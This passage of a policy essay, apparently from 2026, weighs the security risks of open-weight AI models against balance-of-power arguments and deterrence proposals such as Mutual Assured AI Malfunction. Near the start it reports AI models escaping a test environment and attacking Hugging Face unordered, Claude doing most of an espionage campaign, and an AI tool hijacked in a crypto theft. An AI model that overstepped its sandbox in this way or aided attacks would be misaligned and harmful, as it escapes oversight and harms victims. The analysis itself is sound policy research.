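Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in the espionage campaign, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The methods were mostly familiar and relied on freely available hacking tools, so Claude gave the group a lot of cheap labour but no technique that skilled hackers lacked. It also sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

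Booz Allen adds a report from August 2026 that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. The consultancy sells cyber defence and wants the United States to buy more of it, so its claim that AI attackers have crossed a "critical threshold" calls for some caution.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, though nobody had ordered them to. Booz Allen describes an intrusion into Hugging Face's working network, while The Decoder writes that the company fended off the attack with real effort. Both accounts could be right if Hugging Face stopped the models after they got in.

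In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The hackers had prepared for months, using sham job interviews among other methods, and had hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

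In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a commentary from September, security specialist Sanabria (2026) finds good evidence that criminals use AI to write deceptive emails, copy websites and carry out parts of an attack. He had not seen an increase in attacks on previously unknown flaws, the kind of flaw Mythos Preview found by the thousand. He argues that criminals want easy money and can still make plenty of it from flaws that are years old.

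The record of AI-assisted attacks is probably biased towards those that used hosted models. Anthropic found both of its 2025 cases because the attackers were using its computers. A group that runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines leaves no logs on an AI company's servers, and its victims may not be able to tell that AI was involved. So the small number of documented attacks with open-weight models is only weak evidence that few have happened.

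### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if it reached criminals or hostile states. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, treated such warnings as testable predictions. In early October he wrote that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little had changed. He thought the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April.

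A rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now expects an expensive and turbulent period in which the industry has to change how it maintains software. A rise in disclosed flaws is ambiguous evidence of danger, since defenders may have found each flaw before attackers did.

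One weakness of his test is that GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Mythos Preview. By then Anthropic's partners had been fixing flaws all summer, and the worst ones may no longer have been exploitable. Releasing Mythos openly in April would have given attackers the same ability with no warning to anyone. The quiet September shows that a release after a head start was survivable, which is partly an argument for the head start. GLM-5.3 also scored a little below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, so it may not have been an equal test.

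### What defenders gain from open weights

Open-weight models also help the people they put at risk. A hospital or bank can run one on its own computers, without sending private data to an AI company, and adapt it to specific tasks. It can also rely on the model not to change or become unavailable, as Fable 5 was for 19 days in June. AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, replies that this is overstated and that attackers adapt faster. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

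Safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whoever makes it. Anthropic tries to address this by checking who the user is. In October 2026 it opened a programme with three levels of access, through which security professionals can apply to use its best models with fewer blocks. This works for a security company with staff to fill in the application, but it is less helpful to a volunteer who maintains a small piece of open-source software, or to an organisation in a country whose access the US government might cut off. They may have good reason to prefer a model they can download and keep.

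### Using the lag

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with the best closed models can find and fix flaws before everyone else has similar tools. Their gain depends on how quickly fixes reach people's computers. Suppose defenders need one month to find a flaw and another to write the fix, and half of the remaining computers install it each month after that.

| Lag | Months left for installing the fix | Computers still unpatched | New infections caused by each infected computer |
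|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 25% | 5 |
| 7 months | 5 | 3% | 0.6 (the worm dies out) |

The last column assumes a worm that tries to infect 20 computers from each one it infects. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how the difference between 4 and 7 months, the two ends of AISI's range, can determine whether a worm spreads.

Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it sends users the update, so anyone can compare the old and new code and work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for six Firefox releases. The model turned them into working exploits for about $1,000 each. A user could have lost files just by visiting a website set up for the attack. More than 200 million people use Firefox, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart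 (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

Lambert points out that the exploit is only one step of an attack, since an attacker would still have to get people to visit the website. Even so, the test matters for how quickly owners must install fixes. After Microsoft patched the flaw behind EternalBlue, owners had two months to install the patch before WannaCry. If a cheap model can develop an exploit from the patch itself, owners may have only days, and the lag between closed and open models no longer protects them.

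More capable closed models already exist. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models, in every run they completed, broke into the well-secured network that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had both failed to break into. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones during 2027.

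## Whether many holders of powerful AI would check one another

Open-weight models make strong AI available to anyone who can afford to run it. Some people see this as a safeguard, because a government or company can't easily dominate people who have the same technology. Their reasoning roughly extends Waltz's argument about states to companies, hospitals and individuals.

### The case for giving everyone access

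Jeremy Howard gives the fullest statement of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for companies developing the most capable models. He argues that general-purpose models, like computers and pens, can always be used for harm. To rule out misuse, a government would therefore have to deny most people access to the model itself and let them use only a restricted service. The few with full access could retrain the model, study how it works and use it to build a better one, which would increase their lead.

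If AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing fear, Howard expects people to steal the weights, bribe someone for them, or seek jobs at the companies and agencies that control them. The technology would then end up with the rich and the ruthless, who could become more powerful than any state. If AI is less powerful, ordinary liability law can handle it, in his view. Instead of licensing, Howard would regulate risky uses and give everyone the full model, because he thinks most people would use it to create and protect.

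Parts of the essay are out of date. Howard thought volunteers could train rival models by pooling their gaming computers, but companies produced the leading open-weight models of 2026. He also wrote that "we have time", citing a forecast that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043, which now looks much too low. His argument about the gap in power doesn't depend on either claim, and faster progress makes it more urgent.

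Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a 2024 interview with TIME that if somebody built a badly behaved AI, smarter and better ones would take it down, as police and armies do with dangerous people.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is less sure in *d/acc* (2025) that this would happen by itself. He thinks decentralised and democratic politics does well when defence is easy, but when defence is hard he expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest. He therefore wants people to speed up protective technologies without giving central authorities more power. According to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, he has since proposed to "mandate more diffusion", which would force companies to share technology.

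People who work on open models in 2026 often make narrower claims. In *Open Language Models*, an October lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) listed fear of concentrated power and commercial interest among four reasons for wanting such models, but he put himself and LeCun among those who want them for scientific progress. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. He objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work on the best models, and he proposes a well-funded research commons rather than "openness at all costs".

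### Domination and misuse

Wide access could plausibly make it harder for one company or government to dominate everyone else. If many countries and companies can run comparable models on their own machines, nobody can disable all the models by controlling one supplier. In this respect, wide access resembles a balance of power. It gives much less protection against a single holder who misuses the technology, as the distinction between balancing and deterrence suggests.

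Even against domination, sharing the weights is only a partial remedy, because it doesn't give anyone more chips. A company with 100,000 chips can run thousands of copies of a model for every one that a hospital runs. Users of open models also depend on the few companies that build them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined included the full recipe for its training data. If these companies stopped releasing models, everyone else would keep the old ones but soon fall behind.

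Having a model is also different from being able to use it. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers complained most about the cost of computing, followed by security and maintenance. Mozilla campaigns for open software, which makes a finding unfavorable to open models more credible. The finding also supports Konwinski's view that a counterweight needs money and machines as well as published weights.

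The gap in ability between open and closed models looks small enough for open models to matter to the balance of power. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that each generation of open models catches up in half the time the previous one took. But a lead of a few months could be decisive if a company used it to build the next model faster, which is the feedback loop Howard worried about.

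### If a bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, realises that anyone can make a bomb from some glass, a metal object and a battery.

Szilard can't keep this secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the idea. If he convinces President Roosevelt, the government can close university physics departments, but the expelled students will try to guess what the danger was, and some will guess right. Somebody will publish the secret to impress colleagues or protest the ban. Spies will carry it abroad, and foreign scientists will discover it for themselves.

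The government could restrict the materials instead. It could hardly eliminate metal, but it could ban glass and seize batteries. People would still hide some, and broken glass would lie around for years. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists and people who are merely curious to destroy many cities. The survivors would live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the police might immediately execute anyone they caught with banned materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody left can build a bomb.

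Nobody would be safe in a world where everyone had the weapon. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He thinks deterrence would fail against them even if the police were certain to catch every one. Neighbours with their own bombs could retaliate after an attack, but they couldn't prevent the city's destruction.

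Bostrom defines the devastation of civilisation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. A technology could cause this by making moderate destruction so easy that hundreds of people would each destroy a city, or by making extreme destruction moderately easy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

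He doesn't claim that such a technology exists, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that nobody will ever invent one. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, according to an abstract of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. Even so, the thought experiment refutes the general claim that wide distribution makes every technology safe, so LeCun and Howard need the narrower claim that AI is unlike an easy bomb because it also helps people defend themselves.

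### The policies Bostrom considers

Bostrom would slow the most dangerous research and speed up protective work. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because a cheaper method would weaken a barrier that has kept nuclear weapons rare. He rejects stopping all technological development, which he thinks would be unrealistic and ruinous.

He also doubts that making people less destructive would help much. He estimates that halving the number of willing attackers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Suppose it could take anywhere from one attacker to a million to devastate civilisation, and each of the six tenfold steps in that range is equally likely. Halving the number of attackers reduces it by about 0.3 of a step, so it prevents disaster in only 0.3/6, or 5%, of the possibilities.

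That leaves policing good enough to stop almost every attack in advance, and a global authority that can make every state carry it out. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send everything to AI programs, which alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output. Governments couldn't build it quickly once a threat appeared, so he considers building it beforehand and keeping it on standby.

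He warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He also warns that a standby system risks "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can use it. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) objects that the loss of liberty wasn't worth it in two earlier cases where the threat was real: Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, and terrorists at the time Edward Snowden exposed the National Security Agency's surveillance. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI makes mass surveillance easier, and that once a government has the ability, the only restraint is the public's expectation that it won't do such things.

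Surveillance would also flag many innocent people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 each year, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each person who would destroy a city. Whoever ran the system would also have the concentrated power that Howard wants to prevent.

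### The arithmetic of many holders

Bostrom notes that when many people can each take an action on their own, the chance that somebody takes it approaches certainty as their number grows. Suppose each of N holders has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

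1 − (1 − p)^N

The table sets p at 1 in 10,000. Its last column shows how low p would have to be to keep the yearly chance at 1%.

| Holders | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years | p that keeps the yearly chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 1 in 900 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 1 in 10 million |

Nine states have nuclear weapons, but the number of people who control them can be larger. Bostrom notes that during the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters had all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

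Holders of AI wouldn't act independently. Many would run the same few models, so one newly discovered trick could tempt or enable them all at once. If each of 1,000 holders had a 0.01% chance of attacking in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one attack would be 9.5% if they acted independently. If they always acted together, it would drop to 0.01%, but there would be 1,000 attacks at the same time. The average number of attacks is the same in both cases, but a country that could survive one attack might not survive 1,000 at once. Attackers also imitate each other, so the first disaster could make the other holders more likely to attack.

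The holders wouldn't all have the same p either. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 each have a 10% chance of attacking and the rest have none. The average is still 1 in 10,000 and an attack is still almost certain, but a supplier who could identify those 100 people and deny them access would remove the whole risk. A company can try this with customers of a hosted model, but not with people who download the weights.

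The value of p also depends on what the technology can do. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026. If 100,000 groups had run it with p at 1 in 10,000, we would expect 2.5 catastrophes within three months, and the chance of having none would be only about 8%. No such catastrophe is known to have followed, so p is probably much lower for models this capable, unless few people are running them. A more capable model could have a higher p.

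Howard objects that p may be higher when there are few holders, because nobody else is strong enough to stop them. If each of nine dominant holders had a 1% yearly chance of trying to seize power with AI, the chance that at least one would try in a given year would be 8.6%, close to the figure for 1,000 holders in the table. The formula can't settle the argument without an estimate of how p changes with N.

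LeCun's argument also implies that p would fall as the number of holders grows, because more defenders would stop more attacks. Going from 1,000 holders to 100,000 multiplies the number of possible attackers by 100. To keep the yearly chance at 9.5%, better defence would have to make each holder 100 times less likely to succeed. If it made them only ten times less likely, the chance would rise to 63%.

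### When both sides get stronger

Whether defence could improve that much depends on how attack and defence respond to greater effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders increase their effort in the same proportion, and presents a simple model of the search for software flaws.

A program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of usable flaws is

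A × (N − D) / N

Here is what happens in a program with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

More searching helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Past the halfway point it helps the defender, who has by then found most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasions, where a defender with enough troops can cover the whole front. They call it offensive-then-defensive scaling.

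The defender has to find nearly all the flaws, though, because an attacker may need only one. In this example, the expected number left falls to about one only after the defender has found 99 out of 100. The model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers add as they keep writing code. But if both sides search with the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps the defender. This is an argument for letting defenders use any AI model that attackers have.

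Defence doesn't always win in the end. Garfinkel and Dafoe also considered a ship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If each interceptor works 80% of the time, about two missiles get through in an attack of ten, and about 20 in an attack of 100. The ship probably can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way, so scaling up keeps favouring the attacker.

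### Software flaws and pathogens

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders eventually win if they can fully protect each point of attack and cover all the points. The two left attacks with pathogens for future work, but these conditions help to show why biology is harder to defend than software.

| | Software flaw | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| The specific remedy | A patch that the maker can copy for almost nothing | A vaccine or drug that factories make dose by dose |
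| Finding weaknesses first | Defenders can search the code and correct it | Scientists can't redesign the human body |
| Covering everything | Possible in principle for a fixed program | Hard with vaccines, easier with clean air and masks |
| If defenders are late | Owners can disconnect and restore many computers | People may already be dead |

Faster vaccine design helps less than it seems to. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the covid virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain became the first Western country to approve a covid vaccine that December. Testing and manufacturing took most of the intervening months, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved little time. LeCun's picture of good AI defeating bad AI therefore fits contests between programs much better than contests that depend on factories and clinics.

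The best defences against pathogens may therefore be general ones, such as air filtration and monitoring for outbreaks, along with control of the materials. Bostrom suggests having a few closely watched companies supply DNA, so that people don't buy their own machines to make it. Howard says that securing DNA printers would be a big job, but much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers. Both therefore favour controlling DNA synthesis, although they disagree about AI models. Such control would help only as long as attackers still needed the equipment.

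History may also suggest that such worries are exaggerated. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technology has seldom given attackers a lasting advantage. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, accepts that the rate of deaths in conflict shows no obvious long-run trend, but objects that deaths don't measure the balance between attack and defence. For example, nuclear weapons made it far easier to destroy a city, but the death rate doesn't reflect this because nobody has used one in war since 1945.

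### Are defenders keeping pace?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed and mostly about software. Mythos Preview found so many flaws that earlier searches seem to have been far from complete. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's account, more searching by both sides helps attackers at that stage. But defenders got Mythos Preview first and fixed many flaws before open-weight models caught up.

Installing the fixes is the weaker part of the defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but many computer owners hadn't installed the patch when WannaCry spread. Attackers can now use AI to turn a published fix into an exploit, so a defender's discovery can briefly help attackers. The number of disclosed flaws doesn't show whether defenders are ahead, because it doesn't show how many flaws are left. A more informative test would be to search the same programs repeatedly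 with better models and see whether the number of serious new flaws falls.

The 2025 biology trial with novices measured only whether AI helped people do laboratory work, so it didn't test whether health agencies could respond faster. Evidence that defenders can handle hackers who use open models would not show that they could handle a pathogen.

Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, reject the choice between leaving AI to a few companies and letting powerful open models spread without adequate oversight. For software, one possible middle course is to give defenders a new ability some months before everyone else. Defenders got such a head start in 2026 with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic deliberately caused only part of the delay. The rest was the time open models took to catch up.

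## Proposals to restrain AI by deterrence and joint control

If powerful AI spreads to everyone, restraining its use is mostly up to the people who have it. Other proposals would have governments restrain one another, either by threatening a rival's AI projects or by jointly controlling what those projects need. Many borrow from nuclear policy.

### What scholars borrow from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Toby Ord, for example, studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. He concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until the last moment, because even with the Manhattan Project's level of security, their rivals would be close behind. Others examine the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under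 an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Many works propose an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, though most also stress that agency's weaknesses. Newer works study the rules for nuclear power stations, such as laws that make operators liable for accidents but cap their liability.

These works acknowledge that AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons have only one use. Software is harder to monitor than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology changes faster than institutions can respond. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

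Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is still useful. Theories of deterrence give researchers precise terms for describing rivalry, including how AI differs. Failures such as the Baruch Plan show what to avoid. And because statesmen once took international control of atomic energy seriously, equally ambitious ideas for AI seem less eccentric. But nuclear history can be used this way to support any bold policy, including a dangerous one. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, according to Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Hatz chose only works that studied a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so her sample was unlikely to include many people who think the comparison is useless.

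Gibbons thinks the comparison captures the danger of giving one person too much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But the harm from a model comes later, from people the company doesn't control. She quotes an essay in which Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche wrote that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. A company that publishes a model's weights gives them to everyone, while a state keeps the missiles it deploys. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) adds that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

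### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI.

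Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state with sole control of it might invent weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear arsenals would no longer protect them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives a hypothetical example. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, the next decade would bring a century of progress. Navies might then be able to find the missile submarines that provide much of today's second-strike capability.

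Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before that happens. Each government would watch the others' AI projects and say which kinds it regarded as a bid for dominance. If it detected such a bid, it would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally threats against other targets. A government that expected this response would have less reason to make one.

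A formal model shows why the nuclear version of deterrence doesn't carry over directly. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile only when the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the fixed cost of striking. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 122 when π is 90%, or 9,100 when π is 10%. A secure second-strike force therefore makes waiting safe for both sides. In the model, neither side has such a force in a race for superintelligence. The loser can't retaliate against a state that dominates it, and if the winner loses control of its AI, both suffer.

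This means q is high in the condition B < (p − q) × C, because a state that holds back may lose everything anyway. MAIM is meant to lower q by giving that state a way to stop its rival.

The premise of total domination is open to doubt. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and that it could probably steal a leading model. Either country might also protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a short lead could become decisive once AI systems do AI research autonomously. If research then went ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed.

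### Would a government see the danger in time?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and find that sabotage of AI projects doesn't clearly meet any of them.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | AI rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger | A launch | No obvious point in gradual progress |
| Visibility | Others see the missiles coming | Developers may hide their work, or outsiders may misjudge it |
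| Attribution | The victim knows who fired | An attacker could imitate another country |
| The means to respond survive | Very likely | Unclear |
| The response succeeds | Very likely | Unclear, since owners can rebuild data centres |
| Owners keep control of the technology | Very likely | Unclear |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Yes | Not yet |

The nuclear column makes nuclear deterrence look somewhat more reliable than it was. Radar operators in 1962 wrongly thought a missile was about to hit Tampa, and the Soviet navy did not know that American submarines could trail its own.

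Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on preventing a rival's success, so it needs neither retaliation nor attribution. This answers some of the objections, but it makes seeing what rivals are building more important, because a government that acts first has to judge what an unfinished project will become rather than wait to respond to an attack.

Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how that judgement could go wrong. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. American officials said they were surprised when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, having developed it with far less infrastructure than American companies used. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might also mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

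Such mistakes could be common. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that intelligence agencies assess 1,000 large AI projects, of which 20 are real bids for dominance. They recognise 90% of the real bids and wrongly raise the alarm over 10% of the rest. They would then raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about five in six would be false. If the agencies demanded stronger evidence, they would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the real bids.

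A red line is a limit that triggers the response when crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw one at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human help. MIRI, a Californian research institute that favours halting advanced AI development, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about the last point at which a government could act. Automation also increases gradually, so no single step obviously crosses the line. A model trained to write software may turn out to be good at AI research even if nobody intended it.

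Hendrycks and Khoja think that a recursion would take months or years, leaving time to act, and that inspections could support earlier limits. MIRI finds the argument about inspections circular because governments are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when the threat applies.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has shut down the American power grid to find out where the limit is. The example is weak because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone, and because a national blackout is much easier to recognise than a dangerous research project.

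### Could sabotage stop a determined state?

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they can resume from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Chips spread over many sites, from different makers and under different owners, would be harder to destroy. In war games about superintelligence, players often had the United States and China sabotage each other. This slowed both sides, but MIRI knew of no game in which it stopped them. The games reflect what their players and designers believe, so they are only mild support for the argument.

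Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison gives their case little support, since the bombing seems to have set Iran back by months and left inspectors knowing less than before. Data centres are easier targets than uranium in tunnels, though, because they are huge and give off a lot of heat. Hendrycks and Khoja add that rivals could block the fragile supply chain for advanced chips for months or years.

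Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND raised a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and so does a state whose project is sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Suppose that dominance is worth 1,000 to a state, a sabotaged project wastes 10, and sabotage succeeds with probability s. The state expects to gain by trying unless

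(1 − s) × 1,000 < s × 10

This requires s to be above 99%. If sabotage works only 80% of the time, the loss from failure has to be more than 250 to deter the attempt, and the wasted project accounts for only 10 of that. The rest has to come from further punishment, such as attacks on other industries or on the armed forces. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic and considers such threats much more dangerous. It adds that cautious leaders might be deterred by a lower chance of failure than this calculation implies, while frightened ones might take the risk anyway.

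Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if a rival continues its project. The rival has to spend money protecting the project, and may choose safer methods that are less likely to provoke an attack. If it refuses all inspection and puts its computers in bunkers, the others learn something about its intentions. This is a weaker claim than that the threat would deter the rival, and it fits the war games better.

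### Keeping sabotage from starting a war

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to limit escalation. Rivals would discuss their red lines in advance and begin with the mildest measures. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a race. They would also press for inspections, so that they need not rely on spying alone.

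The small first steps are meant as a warning, which works only if the target knows that somebody attacked it and why. Anonymous sabotage can delay a project, but the victim may mistake it for an equipment fault or blame the wrong country. So attribution matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge.

Wildeford and Delaney worry most about retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a similar threat as evidence that vague limits can deter, but such a threat would also discourage China from sabotaging an American data centre. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case MAIM would fail. Governments now treat AI training as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change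 as officials come to see a bid for superintelligence as a threat to their country's survival.

MAIM's proponents also argue that critics blame it for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Whether this is fair depends on which of two claims they are making. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes between the claim that threats of sabotage will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone and the claim that people should try to bring about such a standoff. If states are going to sabotage each other regardless, agreed limits can only help, but if they aren't, publicly preparing to bomb data centres could create the crisis it is meant to control.

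Some researchers at RAND draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, so that neither an attack nor a rival's head start would look decisive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The superpowers protected their missiles because an arsenal that could survive an attack made attacking pointless. MAIM, by contrast, depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Nuclear history can support either policy, and Pruet and colleagues report that security experts have not agreed on what stability would require.

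### A separate policy for terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a separate non-proliferation policy, rather than MAIM, to deal with terrorists and criminals. A group that runs a downloaded model on a few rented machines has no giant data centre to sabotage, and a sect like Aum Shinrikyo might not care about the threat. The policy aims to keep dangerous AI out of such groups' hands by controlling advanced chips, protecting model weights against theft, and using safeguards that make models refuse dangerous requests.

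This avoids a common mistake in arguments about balance of power, but it depends heavily on the second policy. Even if a balance between the United States and China held, a criminal could still use a model that a company in either country had published. Hendrycks and colleagues describe weights as "irreversibly proliferated" once someone releases them.

### Chips as the new enriched uranium

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to a chokepoint. Developers need huge numbers of them to train a leading model, only a few dozen advanced factories can make them, and a government can count them, as it can uranium.

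The resemblance to uranium has limits. Hatz cites Girish Sastry and colleagues, who note that chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation. Ordinary businesses also use chips in enormous numbers. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million chips dedicated to AI. And the number of chips needed for a given ability falls as algorithms improve, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen comparably. If the chip requirement halved every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in three years, so a fixed limit would soon let dangerous projects through.

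In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of MIRI rated how ready the tools for controlling AI are. A high rating means no technological hurdles remain, though political ones may.

| Measure | Technical readiness |
|---|---|
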